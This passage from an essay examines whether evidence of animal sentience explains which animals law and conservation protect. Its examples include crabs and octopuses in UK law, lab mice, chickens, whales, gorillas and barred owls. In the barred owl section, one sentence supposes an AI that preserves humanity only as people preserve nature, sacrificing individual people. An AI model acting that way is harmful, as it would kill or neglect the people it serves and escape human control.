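Cage and fur laws govern how farmers keep animals that the law already protects, but lawmakers first have to decide which animals to protect. If they follow the evidence about animals' minds, the law should cover the species that scientists understand best and leave out those whose feelings are still in doubt.

Evidence of sentience played little part in the earliest laws protecting animals. The Massachusetts Bay Colony forbade cruelty to domestic animals in 1641, although *Ethics and animal sentience*, from the London School of Economics (LSE), calls Britain's Cruel Treatment of Cattle Act of 1822 the world's first law against cruelty to animals. The 1822 act protected horses, donkeys, sheep and cattle. Dogs were not protected until 1835, though few people can have thought that a dog felt less than a sheep. In 1876 Parliament required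 scientists to hold a license for painful experiments on living vertebrates. It set extra conditions for dogs, cats, horses, donkeys and mules, probably because people were fond of them.

### Eight signs that a crab can suffer

The strongest case for a link between evidence and protection is recent. In 2020 Britain's environment department, Defra, commissioned LSE's consulting arm to review whether two groups of invertebrates are sentient. They were the decapod crustaceans, such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps, and the cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies and looked for eight signs:

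1. The animal has nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to harmful stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different sources.
3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers or local anesthetics change how it responds to injury.
5. It weighs a threat against a possible reward.
6. It protects itself flexibly when hurt or threatened, for example by guarding a wound.
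7. It learns new associations, which takes more than getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it.
8. When injured, it behaves as if it values a painkiller.

An experiment by the biologist Robyn Crook, published in 2021, illustrates the last sign. She injected octopuses with dilute acid, and they avoided the chamber where they had felt it. Injured octopuses that got a local anesthetic came to prefer the chamber where they had received it, but uninjured octopuses given the same drug did not.

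Birch and colleagues rated how confident they were that each group of animals showed each sign of sentience. "High confidence" meant the evidence convinced them but left some room for reasonable doubt, and "very high" meant it left none. "Low confidence" meant the evidence was thin, not that the animals probably lacked the sign. If a group showed seven or more signs with high or very high confidence, they counted this as very strong evidence of sentience. Five or six counted as strong evidence, and three or four as substantial evidence.

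| Animals | Signs with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Squid and cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Below the lowest grade |
| Penaeid shrimps, which include most farmed shrimp | 1 | Below the lowest grade |

The count is only a rough measure. The psychologist Nicola Clayton points out in the foreword that the two signs involving painkillers may be correlated, so counting both could overstate the evidence. The low scores also partly reflect a lack of research, since scientists have barely studied penaeid shrimps. Birch and colleagues still recommended protecting every cephalopod and decapod. They argued that the law already protects all vertebrates by generalizing from a few well-studied species, such as laboratory rats.

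According to Defra's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), the review came out on November 19, 2021, and the House of Lords amended a pending bill to include both groups on December 6, only 17 days later. The minister for animal welfare, Lord Goldsmith, gave the findings as the reason: "The science is now clear that crustaceans and molluscs can feel pain" (from a journal notice of the *Review*). Few people are fond of crabs, so affection can't explain much of the change. But campaigners had been pressing for it before Defra commissioned the review, and the amendment required very little of the government.

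### What recognition has done for lobsters

The UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* required little change because it doesn't regulate anyone who catches, sells or cooks a lobster. It requires the government to maintain an Animal Sentience Committee, which may report on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to a policy's harmful effects on animals. Ministers must respond to a report within three months, not counting parliamentary breaks. The committee's recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. Defra says that animal welfare need not take precedence over other considerations.

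A government can therefore give due regard to animals and still have them shot. ShootingUK's *Sentience committee backs deer culling policy* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the committee found Defra had given due regard to animals in its policies on deer and grey squirrels, although the committee wanted a review of shooters' competence.

Birch and colleagues had recommended much more for lobsters and crabs. They wanted Parliament to bring both under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes it a crime to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering. They also wanted a ban on boiling decapods alive wherever a more humane method is available, unless the cook stuns them effectively first.

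By late 2026 neither had happened in full. Veit (2026) explains in *Breaking News* that the Animal Welfare Act still left out both decapods and cephalopods. The law on animal experiments covered octopuses but not crabs, and the reverse was true of the rules on killing animals. The Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'* (2026) drew attention to the mismatch in January. The committee sent the opinion to members of Parliament in February and noted that the government did not have to respond.

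Boiling is where lobsters have come closest to a practical gain. The rules on killing already forbid causing a decapod "avoidable" pain. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) sets out the argument that this makes live boiling illegal:

- Boiling can take several minutes to kill a lobster.
- A competent person can kill one in no more than ten seconds by splitting its whole body.
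- A cook who boils a live lobster therefore causes pain that he could have avoided.

The Animal Law Foundation, a charity, put this argument to Defra and threatened to sue, according to Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025). In December 2025 the UK government's *Animal welfare strategy for England* promised guidance stating that live boiling is not acceptable, but set no date. SAGB (2026), the shellfish industry's trade association, complained in January that nobody had told the industry what the existing rules meant in practice. When the foundation and its allies wrote to the Welsh government in July, they could still cite only the promise of guidance. In November the Animal Welfare Committee (2026), which advises the government, listed its review of decapod welfare among projects to start later.

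The evidence did help lobsters here, because campaigners could use it to show that a particular kind of suffering was avoidable. Even if every cook obeys, though, this is grade 1 on the scale of accommodation, because the lobster dies faster but is still killed for food. Some other countries acted sooner. Species Unite's campaign page *No Animal Deserves to Be Boiled Alive* lists Austria, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland among the places that have banned live boiling.

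### Banning octopus farms before they existed

Birch and colleagues were convinced that any octopus farming would seriously harm the animals' welfare, because octopuses are solitary and often attack each other in confined spaces. For similar reasons, Washington State banned octopus farming in March 2024, and California followed in September with a law that also stops businesses from selling farmed octopus. California's legislature cited octopuses' intelligence and capacity to feel pain.

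Neither state had a commercial octopus farm, so the bans put nobody out of business. Both still let people catch and eat wild octopuses. Birch and colleagues had said that a similar ban in Britain would have no immediate benefit, and they could find no humane method of killing octopuses that was practical on a large scale at sea. If legislators had been concerned only about octopus minds, they might have started with the octopuses that people were already killing.

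The bans may still matter later. A company in Spain has planned a farm that could produce about a million octopuses a year, and if such businesses succeed, others will want to copy them. Legislators who expect farmers to mistreat an animal may find it much easier to ban the farms before any open, when the industry has no workers, lenders or local politicians to defend it.

### Laboratory mice without the Animal Welfare Act

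American law on animal experiments is a strong counterexample to the idea that protection follows evidence. The federal Animal Welfare Act requires laboratories to meet standards for housing and veterinary care, consider alternatives to painful procedures and accept government inspections. It covers dogs, monkeys, rabbits, guinea pigs and hamsters, but not rats, mice or birds bred for research.

Ignorance about animals can't explain which ones the law leaves unprotected. Scientists have probably studied the laboratory mouse more thoroughly than any other mammal except humans. They test painkillers on mice because mice respond to pain much as people do, and a scale published in 2010 lets them judge how much pain a mouse is in from its face. The main American law on laboratory animals excludes laboratory rats, even though evidence from rats is part of the reason British law protects all vertebrates.

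The Department of Agriculture excluded rats, mice and birds by regulation in the early 1970s. In 2000 it settled a lawsuit by agreeing to start regulating them. Research groups objected to the cost and paperwork, and in 2002 Congress wrote the exclusion into the law through an amendment by Senator Jesse Helms.

Because laboratories don't have to report these animals to the department, nobody knows how many there are. Larry Carbone, a laboratory-animal veterinarian, estimated the number in the journal *Scientific Reports* in 2021. He obtained records from 16 large institutions and found that rats and mice made up about 99.3 percent of their mammals. The whole country had reported using about 780,000 animals that the Act does cover. If s is the share that rats and mice make up everywhere, their number is

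780,000 × s / (1 − s).

With Carbone's share, this comes to about 111 million a year. Defenders of animal research object that large institutions may keep unusually many mice, and some of them put the total at roughly 10 to 25 million. The estimates differ so much because small changes in s have a large effect on the total, which falls to about 25 million if s is 97 percent and about 15 million if it is 95 percent. Even on the lowest estimate, the Act leaves out more than nine in ten of the animals.

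Many of these mice do have some protection, because institutions that receive money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, must follow a policy that covers all vertebrates. That policy relies heavily on institutions to police themselves, and it doesn't apply to private companies that take no NIH money. It also didn't cover octopuses when scientists and animal groups petitioned the NIH to add them. Veit (2026) reproduces their petition in *Petition to Include Cephalopods as Animals Deserving of Humane Treatment*.

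### Chickens without the slaughter law

The Humane Methods of Slaughter Act of 1958 requires American plants to make cattle, pigs, sheep and other livestock insensible to pain before killing them, with an exception for religious slaughter. The Department of Agriculture doesn't count poultry as livestock. A federal judge upheld that reading in 2008, but an appeals court threw out the ruling a year later because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.

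The United States slaughters more than nine billion chickens a year and about 160 million cattle and pigs. The 1958 law doesn't cover chickens, so it excludes about 98 percent of these animals. There is little dispute about this figure, unlike the one for mice, because inspectors count the animals at the plants. Congress passed the law before the experiments in which hens push doors to reach a nest, but farmers had known for centuries that chickens struggle when hurt. Congress has not added poultry in the decades since those experiments.

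The department does expect plants to follow good commercial practices, partly because rough handling bruises the meat. This protects chickens when hurting them would also damage the product, much as some plants bought Grandin's cattle chutes to make more money.

### The end of American chimpanzee research

Chimpanzees seem to have gained more from research on their minds. In December 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, concluded that most biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary. It proposed allowing such research only if no other method would work, doing it on people would be unethical, and stopping it would significantly slow progress against a serious disease. The National Institutes of Health accepted the recommendations and announced in 2013 that it would retire most of its chimpanzees and keep up to 50 in reserve. In 2015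 it decided to retire the reserve animals too.

Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said that using chimpanzees in research required special justification because they are so close to humans. But by 2015 scientists had little use for the animals. The NIH had received only one application to use its chimpanzees since the new rules, and the applicant had withdrawn it, so retiring them meant giving up little research. Chimpanzees are also expensive to keep and can live for decades.

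Monkeys, like chimpanzees, have complex social lives, and nobody seriously doubts that they can suffer. American laboratories still used about 70,000 monkeys in 2018, mainly because researchers found them much more useful than chimpanzees. Concern for chimpanzees probably raised the standard for justifying experiments on them, and laboratories could then easily comply by stopping, because demand for chimpanzees was falling. If a major vaccine had depended on chimpanzees, the committee's test would have allowed the experiments to continue.

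### Elephants in court

In 2005 researchers put a mirror in an elephant enclosure at the Bronx Zoo. Happy, one of the elephants, repeatedly touched a mark on her head that she could see only in the mirror, which suggests that she recognized herself. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, later asked New York's courts to release her to a sanctuary through habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful imprisonment.

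The state's highest court refused by five votes to two in 2022. The majority did not dispute the expert evidence about elephants and described them as intelligent animals that deserve compassion, but it held that habeas corpus protects only humans. Sebo, in *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood*, notes that the judges also feared an "undeniably slippery slope" from Happy to other animals and other rights. Sending one elephant to a sanctuary might not disrupt much, but the judges were also considering what would follow for pets, farms and laboratories.

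The dissenting judges, Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera, thought the evidence did bear on the case. Wilson pointed out that courts had once used habeas corpus to free enslaved people, whom the law had not treated as full persons, so courts could extend the procedure again.

Colorado's supreme court went further in January 2025, when it unanimously rejected a similar claim for five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. It held that the statute gives habeas corpus to persons and that an elephant isn't one, however sophisticated its mind or social life, so on that reading no discovery about elephants could have changed the result.

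These cases are weaker evidence about human concern than they look, because judges may care about an elephant and still think that only a legislature should give it rights. A judge in Argentina did grant habeas corpus to a chimpanzee named Cecilia in 2016, and she moved to a sanctuary in Brazil. But the American rulings show that a decision-maker can accept everything scientists say about an animal's mind and still find it irrelevant under the rules.

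### Economic use or ignorance

Poore (2026) writes in *Defining a Farmed Animal* that an animal's protection depends partly on whether it counts as "farmed", and argues that it should depend instead on the animal's capacity for good and bad experiences. We can use the laws above to test roughly how often economic use affects protection more than ignorance does.

| Who gets less protection | Who gets more | Does ignorance explain the gap? | Does economic use? |
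|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-bred mice in the US | Laboratory hamsters | No | Yes |
| Chickens at American slaughterhouses | Cattle and pigs | No | Partly |
| Wild-caught octopuses in California | Farmed octopuses | No | Yes |
| Monkeys in American laboratories | Chimpanzees | No | Largely |
| Crabs under Britain's 2006 act | Fish | Partly, until 2021 | Unclear |
| Insects under Britain's Sentience Act | Crabs | Yes | Partly |

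Under American law, a wild-caught rat in a laboratory has protection that a rat bred for research does not. The two belong to the same species and have much the same mind, so the difference comes from whether people bred the rat for research, not from what scientists know about rats.

How much people use an animal doesn't fully predict whether the law protects it. Cattle and pigs are worth a great deal to American farmers, yet the slaughter law covers them. The European Union also has a large poultry industry, but it generally requires plants to stun chickens. The total cost of protection is probably a better predictor. Stunning billions of small birds on fast-moving lines costs an industry more than stunning millions of large animals, and regulating mice would have given laboratories far more paperwork than regulating hamsters did. But the European rules show that even a large cost doesn't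 rule out protection when lawmakers and voters care enough about the animal.

Economic use can also narrow a law that seems to cover an animal. Britain's Animal Welfare Act includes fish but exempts anything that happens in the normal course of fishing. It forbids only "unnecessary" suffering, and a court deciding what is necessary can consider whether the person had a legitimate purpose. Two charities complained in a letter to Defra that people interpret "unnecessary suffering" too permissively, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Putting Animals Back into the Animal Welfare Act* (2026).

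Scientists know so much about mice because laboratories wanted to use them and paid for the research, and the poultry industry had similar reasons to study chickens. The animals that people use most therefore tend to be both well understood and expensive to protect, so the table does not show that understanding an animal causes people to exclude it from legal protection.

Evidence seems to matter most for animals that few people like and that the law has so far ignored. The 2006 act lets ministers add invertebrates only if scientific evidence satisfies them that the animals can feel pain or suffer, but it doesn't require ministers to act on such evidence. Five years after the LSE review, they had not used the power for crabs.

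The next question is whether the law should protect insects. In November 2026, Veit and 125 other academics and professionals asked ministers to set up a process for deciding when the evidence about an animal is strong enough to review its legal status. They were particularly concerned about insects farmed for food and animal feed. Sebo cites an estimate that a quintillion insects are alive at any time, about 120 million for every person. Better evidence that insects can suffer would make the case for protecting them much stronger, but their numbers would also make protection very expensive. If lawmakers wait until the science is settled, a large industry may by then depend on farmed insects, as one already depended on caged hens when scientists first tested which floor the hens preferred.

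## The conservation record

Some of the hopeful side's best evidence comes from conservation, which concerns whether a species survives, while laws against cruelty concern how people treat particular animals. Musk points out that humans could wipe out chimpanzees but choose not to. Whales are a better test, because people nearly wiped out several species, then stopped and let some recover.

### Nearly three million whales

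By the early 1900s, whalers had ships and harpoons that could catch almost any whale in any ocean, and they could soon boil down the carcasses at sea. In *New paper on global whaling totals*, Clapham summarizes a count he published with two colleagues in 2014. They found that industrial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999, about 70 percent of them in the Southern Hemisphere. More than half of all the whales killed were fin or sperm whales. When one species became scarce, the whalers moved on to another.

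Scientists learned about whales largely by working beside the people who killed them. *The Sounding of the Whale*, by the historian Burnett (2012), covers this arrangement, and a review in The New York Review of Books describes how it began. In 1913 an amateur naturalist named Barrett-Hamilton went to the whaling station on South Georgia and measured 294 carcasses before he died of a heart attack. His figures alarmed Sidney Harmer of the British Museum, who wanted to save the whales. The station's yearly catch of humpbacks had dropped from 5,300 to 450 within a decade. But scientists had little power to stop the whalers, who paid for the research and whose ships it was carried out on.

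The International Whaling Commission was founded in 1946 to regulate whaling. In the early 1960s it let three outside experts analyze its catch records by computer, and they found that the whales were heading for extinction. The Dutch delegation answered, "We have to compare scientific evidence and economic necessity."

Most of this science was about how many whales there were and how fast they bred, but Soviet researchers also knew something about whales as creatures with wants. According to The Moscow Times (2023), they recognized that whales were intelligent and felt pain, and discovered that whales communicated with clicks and whistles. Soviet fleets still killed 534,204 whales by Clapham's count and hid a third of them from the commission. Jones, in *Red Leviathan*, puts the Soviet total above 600,000.

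### The song of the humpback

In the mid-1960s the American biologist Roger Payne, who studied how moths hear bats and had never worked on whales, decided to do something for them. Most Americans then cared little about whales and knew them mainly as raw material, according to WNYC Studios' *The Long Loneliness*. Payne obtained recordings from an engineer who had been trying to tape underwater explosions when humpback sounds interfered. He told Boise State Public Radio (2014) that he played the recordings over and over until he noticed that the sounds repeated in a fixed order, which made them songs by a biologist's definition.

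Payne released the recordings as an album in 1970. According to e-flux, it came with a 36-page booklet against whaling, in English and Japanese. A paper in *Science* followed in 1971. The World's *How Pop Music Helped Save the Whales* (2018) reports that the singer Judy Collins sang along with the whales on an album that went gold, and gave the royalties from the whale tracks to Payne's conservation work.

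A reviewer in The New York Review of Books credits the biologist John Lilly with laying the groundwork for the change in American policy. Lilly claimed in 1961 that humans might soon talk with dolphins, and he later called the sperm whale a philosopher with "truly godlike" abilities. Other scientists condemned his book, but he went on to advise the television series *Flipper*.

None of this taught the public much about what whales want. Biologists still disagree about what humpback song is for, and the philosopher Lilly described was a fantasy. The album made people like whales and feel awe at them. So even if the song alone had ended whaling, that would be stronger evidence that affection for animals protects them than that understanding their goals does.

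The dates also make it hard to give the song all the credit. The commission had stopped the commercial hunting of humpbacks before the album came out in 1970. Boise State Public Radio says this happened in 1965, while *Whale, Whale, Everywhere* says the late 1960s. The United States put all large whales on its endangered list in 1970.

### Scarce whales and cheaper oil

The rival explanation is that whaling stopped paying. A simple model shows how. Suppose that whales get harder to find as they become rarer, so that catching one costs k/N, where N is the number left and k is a constant. If a whale sells for a price p, hunters give up when

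N = k/p.

If it costs $1,000 to catch a whale when 100,000 are left, it costs $10,000 when 10,000 are left. If a whale sells for $10,000, hunters stop when about 10,000 are left. If a substitute for whale oil halves the price, they stop at about 20,000. In practice, rising costs protected rare whales less, because a ship looking for fin whales would still kill a rare blue whale if it met one.

Whale catches peaked in the early 1960s, two decades before the whaling moratorium, and then fell. Several national fleets had already stopped whaling by the time the moratorium took effect (Mongabay, 2026).

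Writers disagree about how much substitutes for whale products helped save whales. The journalist Ed Conway holds that governments banned whale products first and industry then found replacements. Messinger and Trembath reply in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice* that coal gas and kerosene saved the sperm whale in the nineteenth century by replacing its oil in lamps, and that synthetic lubricants saved it again in the twentieth. They concede that fossil fuels also powered the ships that killed far more whales in between.

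Messinger and Trembath's best evidence is a 1971 meeting of lubricant makers, where two speakers said the new products matched sperm oil on quality and price. They date the American bans from 1972, but the endangered listing of 1970 had already made importing whale products a crime, so the companies had a pressing reason to find a replacement and to tell customers it worked. Another assessment at the meeting was that few of the substitutes had all of sperm oil's qualities. Still, an oil company chemist had patented methods covering artificial sperm oil in 1939. Chemists probably could have replaced the oil well before they were forced to, and the ban cost American industry little.

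### The 1982 vote

On July 23, 1982, the commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to suspend all commercial whaling from 1986. EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* lists eight countries that still had whaling industries. All except Spain voted against the suspension, so 24 of the 25 countries in favor had no whaling industry to lose. Californians were in a similar position when they voted on how farmers in other states should house pigs.

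Historians and other writers on whaling agree more about the failure of ordinary regulation than about what replaced it. Dorsey (2014) describes decades of diplomacy that failed to create a sustainable industry. The Revelator concludes that appeals to reason and science failed, and that activists succeeded from the 1960s onward by appealing to people's emotions. Jones finds that the Soviet public was turning against its own whalers while Greenpeace confronted them at sea. But George Lipsitz, a scholar of American culture, told The World that the campaign to save the whales was driven by more than animal rights.

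Scarcity and cheaper oil explain most of the fall in the whale catch, but not the total ban, because a commission concerned only with supply could have set low quotas and raised them later. Countries with no stake in whaling chose a quota of zero after a decade in which whales had become some of the best-loved animals in the world.

Events since then also test the model, which predicts that hunters will come back when whales do. *Assessing the recovery of an Antarctic predator from historical exploitation* estimates that humpbacks in the western South Atlantic fell from nearly 27,000 in 1830 to about 450 in the 1950s, and have returned to 93 percent of their original number. Nobody has resumed hunting them commercially. Low demand for whale meat is part of the reason, but public affection for whales must be too, since a government that proposed such a hunt would face an outcry.

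The recovery is uneven. Antarctic blue whales remain at a small fraction of their former numbers. In the North Pacific, humpbacks doubled to about 33,500 between 2002 and 2012, then fell by 20 percent by 2021. *Bellwethers of change* links the decline to a loss of prey and a severe marine heatwave. Japan, Norway and Iceland have all hunted whales commercially since the ban, which the commission can't enforce.

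Fishing now kills far more whales, dolphins and porpoises than whaling does. The commission's spokeswoman told Mongabay that nets and lines kill more than 300,000 a year. Most are small species, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the old catch of large whales, which averaged about 29,000 a year over the century. Fishing crews don't want to catch these animals, and many people who buy the fish are fond of dolphins. The deaths continue because preventing them would mean fishing differently, which would raise costs for boats that have to compete on price.

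### Why mountain gorillas recovered

Researchers have followed wild chimpanzees in Tanzania since 1960 and mountain gorillas in Rwanda since 1967, and know many of them as individuals. Few wild animals are better understood. Yet every species of great ape except our own is endangered or critically endangered, and most populations are shrinking. Maria Voigt and colleagues estimated in 2018 that Borneo had lost more than 100,000 orangutans in 16 years. Many disappeared from forest that was still standing, so people were probably killing them as well as clearing their habitat.

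Mountain gorillas are the exception. Censuses in 2015 and 2018 found 1,063 of them, and a Ugandan official said in the fall of 2026 that early results from a new census showed further growth (Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026)). The recovery is real, but news reports sometimes exaggerate it. allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* (2026) presents the old count as new and compares it with about 300 in 1990, but the 1990 figure seems to leave out one of the two places where the gorillas live.

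Eastern lowland gorillas are a useful comparison because they belong to the same species as mountain gorillas and want much the same things. Tageblatt's *Zahl der Berggorillas in Zentral- und Ostafrika gewachsen* (2026) counts both among the world's most threatened apes. Andrew Plumptre and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the lowland gorillas had dropped from about 17,000 to 3,800 in two decades. A later survey raised the figure to about 6,800, still less than half the earlier number. These gorillas are scattered across a huge area of eastern Congo, where armed groups and miners hunt for meat and rangers often can't go safely.

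Mountain gorillas live in two small blocks of forest that rangers can patrol every day. Foreign visitors also pay $800 in Uganda and $1,500 in Rwanda for a permit to spend an hour with them, and the governments share some of this income with nearby villages. When the pandemic stopped tourism in 2020, poaching in Uganda's parks increased, and a hunter killed a well-known silverback named Rafiki.

A 2011 study of the Virunga mountains by Martha Robbins and colleagues comes closest to showing what works. Between 1967 and 2008, the number of gorillas accustomed to people grew by about 4 percent a year, while the number of other gorillas declined slightly. Guards stayed near the first group every day, and vets could get close enough to remove snares and treat infections. This was possible because people knew the animals. Getting a gorilla accustomed to people takes months or years, and trackers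 have to learn how it reacts to them. But a gorilla that has lost its fear of people can also catch their diseases, which are among the biggest threats it faces.

The tourists who love gorillas most gave up only the price of a vacation, while other people lost their homes or their lives for the gorillas' safety. When Uganda turned the gorillas' forests into national parks in 1991, it evicted the Batwa, who had lived there by hunting and gathering, and most received little or no compensation. In Congo, more than 200 rangers have died protecting Virunga National Park, many of them killed by militias. These are grade 3 costs, though the Batwa did not choose to bear theirs.

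### Which species get the money

The great apes and whales are famous, so they can't show how people treat an average threatened species. *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (Guenard, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) examines about 14,600 conservation projects over 25 years and compares their funding with official assessments of each species' extinction risk. These projects supported only about 6 percent of threatened species, and 29 percent of the money went to species of "least concern", the lowest risk category.

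Science Media Centre Spain's *Conservation efforts focus on a few popular species* (2025) gives a further breakdown of the projects, which ran from 1992 to 2016 and received nearly $2 billion.

| Group | Share of the money |
|---|---|
| Vertebrates | 83% |
| Plants | 6.6% |
| Invertebrates | 6.6% |
| Fungi and algae | Under 0.2% |

Vertebrates receive 83 percent of conservation funding, but it is divided unevenly among them. The ecologist Andy Green points out that amphibians make up a quarter of threatened vertebrates and get barely 2 percent of the funding. If the vertebrates' share were split evenly among their threatened species, amphibians would get about 21 percent, or ten times as much.

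The figures exaggerate the neglect somewhat. Inmaculada Álvarez-Manzaneda, another ecologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that the study counted projects for particular species and left out habitat protection, which can save species that donors have never heard of. But *Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* reports that protected areas cover too little of the habitat of 91 percent of threatened species. It also finds that conservation work is notably insufficient or absent for 58 percent of threatened land species, though some of the work may be missing from the databases.

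Popular animals are also the best studied, but frogs are evidence that knowledge alone doesn't determine which animals donors fund. Biologists have used frogs in laboratories for more than a century, and conservationists completed a worldwide assessment of amphibians' extinction risk in 2004, halfway through the period. American spending is further evidence. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* describes Bellon's finding that a threatened species' popularity on the internet affected its federal funding more than the priority the government had given it based on need.

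### Shooting one owl to save another

Only the individual members of a species have wishes, and a policy that saves the species can be terrible for a great many animals.

The northern spotted owl lives in old forests on the Pacific coast of North America. In the 1990s the United States sharply cut logging on federal land in the region, largely to protect the owl. This is one of the clearest grade 3 cases, although many campaigners wanted to save the ancient trees at least as much as the owl. The owl population still kept declining, partly because the larger barred owl had spread from the east and was driving spotted owls off their territories.

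In August 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to let trained shooters kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years. The shooter plays a recording of a barred owl's call, a resident owl flies in to defend its territory, and the shooter kills it with a shotgun at close range. Hunters in the Galápagos also caught goats by exploiting what goats want. Unlike the goat hunters, the owl shooters often admire the animal they kill. Lowell Diller, a biologist who began killing barred owls in a California trial in 2009, told National Geographic that he shook the first time and that it never stopped being awful.

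Killing barred owls seems to help spotted owls. In an experiment that David Wiens and colleagues reported in 2021, researchers removed 2,485 barred owls from parts of five study areas. Spotted owl populations there then declined by 0.2 percent a year, compared with 12.1 percent in similar areas where barred owls remained.

Animal welfare groups led by Animal Wellness Action object that other barred owls will move in, as beavers do after trapping, so the shooting could never stop. They fear that shooters will mistake spotted owls for barred ones in the dark. They also object to killing a native North American bird for extending its range. They estimate that the whole plan would cost $1.35 billion, based on a grant that worked out at about $3,000 per owl. Removal may be much cheaper in places that are easy to reach.

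The agency replies that without the plan northern spotted owls will probably disappear from most or all of their range. It says the plan would kill less than half a percent of North America's barred owls each year, and that settlers probably helped the birds spread west by planting trees and suppressing fires on the Great Plains. Its Oregon supervisor, Kessina Lee, said the plan was "not about one owl versus another", though it does kill individual barred owls for the sake of spotted owls. The agency's figures show that barred owls will be fine as a species, but this doesn't address an objection made on behalf of the 450,000 individual birds. If an AI preserved humanity only as people preserve nature, humanity could likewise survive while individual people were sacrificed.

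Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to cancel the plan, but the Senate rejected his attempt 72 to 25 in October 2025. Some timber companies had lobbied for the plan because they feared losing it would bring tighter limits on logging. The plan was still in force at the start of 2026, but it permits the killing without requiring it. How many owls die depends on whether agencies, tribes and landowners volunteer and find the money.

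### Understood, liked or harmless

| Case | Well understood? | Widely liked? | Cheap to spare? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large whales, 1900–1960 | Partly | No | No | 0 |
| Large whales since 1986 | Better | Yes | Yes, for most countries | 2 |
| Mountain gorillas | Yes | Yes | No, but tourism pays | 2 for tourists, 3 for some local people |
| Most other great apes | Yes | Yes | Often not | 0 where people hunt them or clear their forest |
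| Most threatened frogs | Fairly well | No | Varies | 0 |
| Spotted owls | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Barred owls | Yes | Yes | Not without losing spotted owls | 0, or 1 for the care taken to kill quickly |

Understanding is the weakest of the three explanations. People understood chimpanzees, frogs and barred owls well and treated them badly or did nothing for them. They decided to save whales while still understanding them rather poorly. Understanding helped most when people had already decided they wanted the animal to live, as with the gorillas' vets.

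An animal's harmlessness better explains why people leave it alone than why they rescue it. A rare frog threatens nobody, but that doesn't lead people to donate money to save it. Barred owls don't harm people either, but they harm another bird that people have decided to save.

Affection is the best predictor of which species get help, at least in the funding figures. It is a much worse predictor of whether the help is enough, because the people who love an animal often don't decide its fate. Someone in Berlin can love orangutans but have no say over a forest in Borneo, where a farmer may earn more from growing oil palms than from leaving the trees standing. Whales had an advantage because by 1982 the countries that wanted to protect them held most of the votes in the International Whaling Commission and had few whaling ships, so they had little to lose from a ban.

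## What the global totals show

A writer could replace whales, gorillas and owls with other examples that make humans look kinder or crueler. Global totals are harder to skew in this way because they include the animals that nobody writes about. The choice of unit still matters, since cattle dominate a total by weight, while fish and shrimp dominate a total by number.

### The weight of the world's mammals

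*The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimates that wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes in total, roughly 3 kilograms for each person alive. Whales, seals and other marine mammals weigh about 40 million tonnes, humans about 390 million, and livestock about 630 million. Domestic dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals combined, and farmed pigs weigh almost twice as much.

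The team started with 392 species of land mammal for which biologists had published worldwide population estimates. They multiplied each species' population by its body weight to estimate its total mass. They then used those species to train a model that predicts the populations of 4,413 other species. The 392 species account for more than half of the total mass across all the species because they include many of the large animals. The team left out house mice and the two common rat species, which live around people and are very hard to count.

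The estimates are uncertain, with 95 percent ranges of 13 to 38 million tonnes for wild land mammals and 20 to 80 million for marine ones. The ecologist Luca Santini and two colleagues thought even these ranges were too narrow. They multiplied local population densities by the size of each species' range and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al* (2024), Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues answered that biologists usually measure density where an animal is common, so this method overestimates the total. By the same method, eastern gray kangaroos would outnumber people in Australia by 20 to 1. But even if the 55 million tonne figure is right, livestock outweigh those 158 species by more than 11 to 1.

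In 2025 the same laboratory extended its estimates back to 1850 using historical databases, including the United Nations' population figures and a database of past land use. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) gives the main results.

| Mammals | 1850 (million tonnes) | Today (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Wild, on land | 70 | 20 |
| Wild, at sea | 130 | 40 |
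| Humans and domesticated mammals | About 190 | 1,100 |

The figure of 190 is a rough calculation from the institute's growth figures, about eightfold for humans and fivefold for domesticated animals. It is consistent with Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025), which reports that wild animals made up around half of all mammal mass in 1850 and roughly 5 percent in 2020. African elephants alone weighed about as much in 1850 as all wild land mammals do now.

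These figures show who gets the world's food and space, but not how people treat individual animals. There are far more cattle than in 1850 because people want beef and milk, and the cattle population would have grown whether farmers were gentle or cruel.

### Counting the animals killed for food

Governments tell the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) how many land animals are slaughtered for meat in their countries. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) adds up these reports to a total of 87.9 billion for 2024, about 11 for every person. Most were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than cattle, pigs and sheep combined. The total rose by 1.85 percent in a year, about twice as fast as the human population.

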